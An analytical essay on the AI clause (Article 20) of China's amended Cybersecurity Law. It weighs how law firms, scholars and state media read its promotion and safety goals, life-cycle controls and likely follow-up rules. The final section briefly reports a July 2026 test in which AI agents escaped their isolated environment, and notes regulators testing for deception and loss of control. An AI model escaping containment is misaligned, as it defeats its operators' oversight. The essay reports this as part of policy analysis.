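### Support or oversight

The state-run newspaper China Daily emphasised safety in one headline and promotion in another within a week. On 24 October 2025, before the vote, its headline said the country would update the law "to strengthen AI oversight". Six days later, it published *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025). Both stories list research, infrastructure, ethics and risk monitoring, and the small late edits to Article 20 hardly explain the change of emphasis. The second headline also overstates AI's place in the revision.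 DLA Piper's *China amendments to Cybersecurity Law effective 1 January 2026* (2025), a law firm's briefing, more accurately describes the amendments as focused on enforcement.

The Library of Congress summary presents the article purely as promotion. It covers state support for research, data and computing power, and the use of AI in cybersecurity, but leaves out ethics, risk monitoring and supervision. CSET's *China Cybersecurity Law 2025*, the page that introduces the Georgetown translation, also identifies the language on state support for AI as the most notable change.

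DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide for companies, does the reverse of the Library's summary. It mentions ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety oversight, but omits research, data and computing power. Barbara Li, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, covers both promotion and safety in IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a newsletter column for privacy professionals, but puts ethics and risk assessment first. Lawyers who advise companies have good reason to start with what regulators might do next.

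Most of Article 20 promotes AI, and only two of its clauses cover ethics and supervision. It is therefore fair to say that the article "mainly promotes AI", but a summary that omits the supervision clause leaves out a commitment the legislature chose to write into law.

### Two goals side by side

The law firm Linklaters sees a "dual approach" in Article 20, which combines support for research, algorithms and infrastructure with "stronger guardrails" covering ethics, risk monitoring and the use of AI to improve cybersecurity. It connects the support to China's 2017 national AI plan and to "AI Plus". It concludes that China wants to lead in AI without sacrificing security, and that companies should expect opportunities and closer scrutiny.

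The text supports this division except in its second paragraph, which encourages people to use AI more, though for a protective purpose, and so is not a guardrail on it. Counting that paragraph as promotional makes the two halves less even than Linklaters suggests.

Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law In Effect* (2026), another law firm's briefing, instead describes the article's philosophy as "promoting development through regulation and ensuring development through security". This makes security a means to development, which fits the reading of the last clause as the purpose of everything before it. But neither firm's formula settles which goal should take priority when the two conflict, and neither does the new Article 3.

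Chinese legal scholars mostly describe promotion and safety as equal goals. Zou writes that the law treats AI neither as a risk to be contained nor as a privileged field exempt from regulation. In his view, focusing only on development would leave face-swapping and voice-cloning abuses unchecked, while focusing only on safety would hold back customer-service bots and office assistants. Xie calls equal weight the core principle that the amended law and the two data statutes set for AI. Article 20 contains no such wording, so this is an interpretation drawn from wider policy.

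Zou counts the higher fines as part of the balance. Linklaters points to a more lenient provision, the new Article 73, which confirms that offenders can receive lighter penalties or none where the general law on administrative penalties allows it, for example after promptly correcting a minor fault. Both provisions affect how strict the amendment is as a whole, but they are little evidence of the balance within Article 20, which the fines do not enforce.

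These scholars have less commercial interest in the subject than law firms do, but they were writing for state-run newspapers. Xie's and Fang Yu's articles both appeared during the national cybersecurity publicity week in September 2026 and were unlikely to criticise a law they were written to publicise. Fang Yu's credits Article 20 with marking out the legal boundaries of AI governance.

Zou's most useful example is an opinion on AI disputes that the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September 2026. It also adopts equal weight as a guiding idea, but adds rules for deciding cases. Courts should generally require fault before holding someone liable for harm involving AI, and should consider the setting, the system's degree of autonomy and its technical transparency. A provider is liable for chatbot text that damages someone's reputation if it receives notice and fails to act promptly. This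 rule divides the risk between the company and the person harmed, which Article 20 does not do. Zou adds that judges will need more cases before the tests for autonomy and transparency become clear.

Li Hewu, deputy director of the Institute for Network Sciences and Cyberspace at Tsinghua University, told Xinhua that security should no longer be "an afterthought" and must become "a core focus of technological innovation". For research funding, that could mean paying for a new model only if its developers test its security from the start. Article 20 sets no security condition on its support for research, so Li's remark is better read as a recommendation than as a description of the law.

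### The claim about life-cycle controls

Haynes Boone gives the strictest reading of the article. According to its key takeaways, the amendment requires operators, including foreign ones, to "consider and deploy risk control mechanisms" across the whole life cycle of AI development. For a developer, this could mean controls at every stage, from collecting training data to withdrawing an old model.

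Article 20 does not support the Haynes Boone briefing's claim of a life-cycle requirement for operators. Its subject is the state, and it mentions neither operators nor a life cycle. The briefing later quotes the article correctly and describes it as a framework provision. By the end, it only advises that multinationals "should" align their AI governance with life-cycle methods.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that Article 20 creates no new binding obligations for AI developers, and Legal 500 largely agrees.

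Haynes Boone may have carried the idea over from other parts of the law. In its section on supply chains, the same briefing says that suppliers must keep network products and services secure throughout their life cycle. That duty applies whether or not the products contain AI.

As advice, life-cycle control is still sensible. DLA Piper's guide describes security guidelines for AI agents that the standards committee TC260 issued in July 2026. They cover five phases:

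- assessment, where an organisation should choose agents with protections such as audit logs;
- preparation, including the use of models filed with the regulator;
- deployment, with the fewest access rights that the agent needs;
- use, with limits on the personal data that staff share with it;
- decommissioning, when the organisation should wipe the agent's data and revoke its credentials.

The guidelines are recommendations, and Article 20 does not make them binding.

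### A basis for later rules

Several lawyers see the article, which imposes no duties, as a possible step toward further rules. Zhang Yanlai, director of the Zhejiang Kenting Law Firm, regards it as a legal foundation for future AI safety regulation, according to an AI-generated digest published by Caixin. Inside Privacy's *China amends Cybersecurity Law and incident reporting regime*, a post on the law firm Covington's blog, says the article signals strategic intent but provides no means of implementation. It expects more specific regulations or technical standards to follow because the Cybersecurity Law is a high-level statute that other rules usually fill in. DLA Piper's guide says more cautiously that the clause is "potentially paving the way" for further regulation.

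This expectation had early official support. MLex's *Beijing signals tougher AI, cybersecurity enforcement as amended law nears* (2025) reports that on 28 November a senior internet official promised tighter oversight of AI under the amended law. New rules followed in 2026, including rules on ethics review and AI companions. In May, three agencies also issued guidelines that set safety requirements for AI agents and promote 19 types of use.

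A short notice from HKU made the most specific forecast, that companies would probably have to undergo safety assessments, algorithm filing and ethics review. The ethics rules came five months later. But according to Legal 500, China already required algorithm filing and security assessments for some services under the rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022.

The lawyers were right to expect more regulation. But the main rules of 2026 do not cite Article 20, so the evidence supports nothing stronger than DLA Piper's "potentially" about the article's own contribution.

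### A substitute for a single AI law

Caixin reads the amendment as a strategic shift away from a single AI law, which had stalled, towards a more flexible and sector-specific framework. Concordia AI similarly sees a strategy of placing AI provisions in existing laws instead of passing a separate one. Zhang Yanlai takes the milder view that adding to existing laws is more practical while a comprehensive law is not ready, which would make Article 20 a stopgap.

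The stopgap reading now looks stronger, because the government promised in May 2026 to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. The text also supports it, since Article 20 has no definitions, regulator or classes of risk and so could not replace a full AI statute. Article 20 covers AI in general rather than specific sectors, so Caixin's description better fits the separate rules for chatbots, labeling and AI companions.

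Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, the lead drafters of China's two best-known academic proposals for an AI law, wrote a 2025 article in *Science* with co-authors including staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Concordia AI's summary, they credit the existing rules with leaving room for innovation by exempting research and open-source models, but argue for harmonising and simplifying the rules, possibly through a single law. The flexibility that Caixin describes has a drawback if companies must piece together their duties from many documents.

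### Law as a signal to industry

Angela Huyue Zhang's 2024 paper *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* helps to explain why a legislature might pass an article with so little legal force. It draws on the legal theorist Richard McAdams' idea that laws have "expressive" power. Even without the threat of punishment, laws can change behaviour by showing people what the authorities want and helping them coordinate. For instance, a provincial official who reads that the state supports computing power may approve a data centre more readily, and a bank may expect the project to have political backing.

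Angela Zhang applied the idea to the generative AI measures and to local AI legislation. She argued that they "offer little protective value to the Chinese public" and instead send industry a strong signal in favour of growth. She noted that the Chinese government is also an investor in AI, a supplier of data and a customer, so it is not strongly committed to strict regulation. American chip controls and a weak economy made it even less willing to regulate strictly. She acknowledged that the fear of losing influence over public discourse gives it one strong motive for control.

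Much of Article 20 fits her account. It imposes no duties, supports the inputs that industry needs, and aims for wider application. Concordia AI independently calls it primarily a "policy signal". The coordination half of her theory fits less well, because the article does not assign tasks to any agency or province.

The signal is also more mixed than her argument suggests. The "AI Plus" initiative had already made state support clear by October 2025, so companies learned little new about it from the article. They may have learned more from its commitment to safety supervision, particularly because the same amendment raised fines. The later ban on virtual partners for minors and the 2026 enforcement campaign also offer the public more protection than she found in the earlier rules. She feared that lenient regulation would lag behind the technology and lead to accidents or even disasters,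 and that warning still applies to the most capable models.

### Severe risks from advanced models

Neither the law firms nor Concordia AI reads "safety supervision" as a commitment to supervise models that help someone build a biological weapon or that escape their operators' control, though the phrase is broad enough to cover them. Linklaters has more familiar threats in mind, such as attacks on machine learning models and the use of generative AI to trick people into giving up information. Concordia AI, which follows severe risks closely, notes that the article does not directly address any specific AI risk, even the use of AI in cyberattacks.

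Xie comes closest to linking the new AI clause to the July 2026 test in which AI agents escaped their isolated environment, as he discusses the clause soon after describing the test. But his main worry is that criminals could exploit such agents, because defences that look for known attack patterns would struggle to stop them. He does not argue that Article 20 requires anyone to check advanced models for escape behaviour before release.

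Other Chinese documents from the same period do discuss severe risks. Carnegie Endowment's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), by Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, published twelve days before the vote, finds that TC260's Safety Governance Framework 2.0 discusses catastrophic risks in more depth than the first version. But according to Concordia AI, TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies, also issued in September 2025, mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and do not mention loss of control. Official practice in late 2025 therefore gives some, but not conclusive, support to the broad reading of "safety supervision".

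Attention to these risks has since grown. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI safety tests. In September, Concordia AI reported in a headline that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from AI in biology. A regulator concerned about these risks could cite Article 20's call for risk monitoring, but it would need another rule to require laboratories to test for them.

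Legal scholars have made their detailed proposals for a future AI law rather than for Article 20. According to Concordia AI, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has outlined a new version of its model AI law that would require developers of foundation models, the large models on which many applications depend, to monitor and assess extreme risks and take technical measures against them. Scholars at China University of Political Science and Law want safety standards for the most advanced models, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. Both groups published their proposals within months of Article 20 taking effect.
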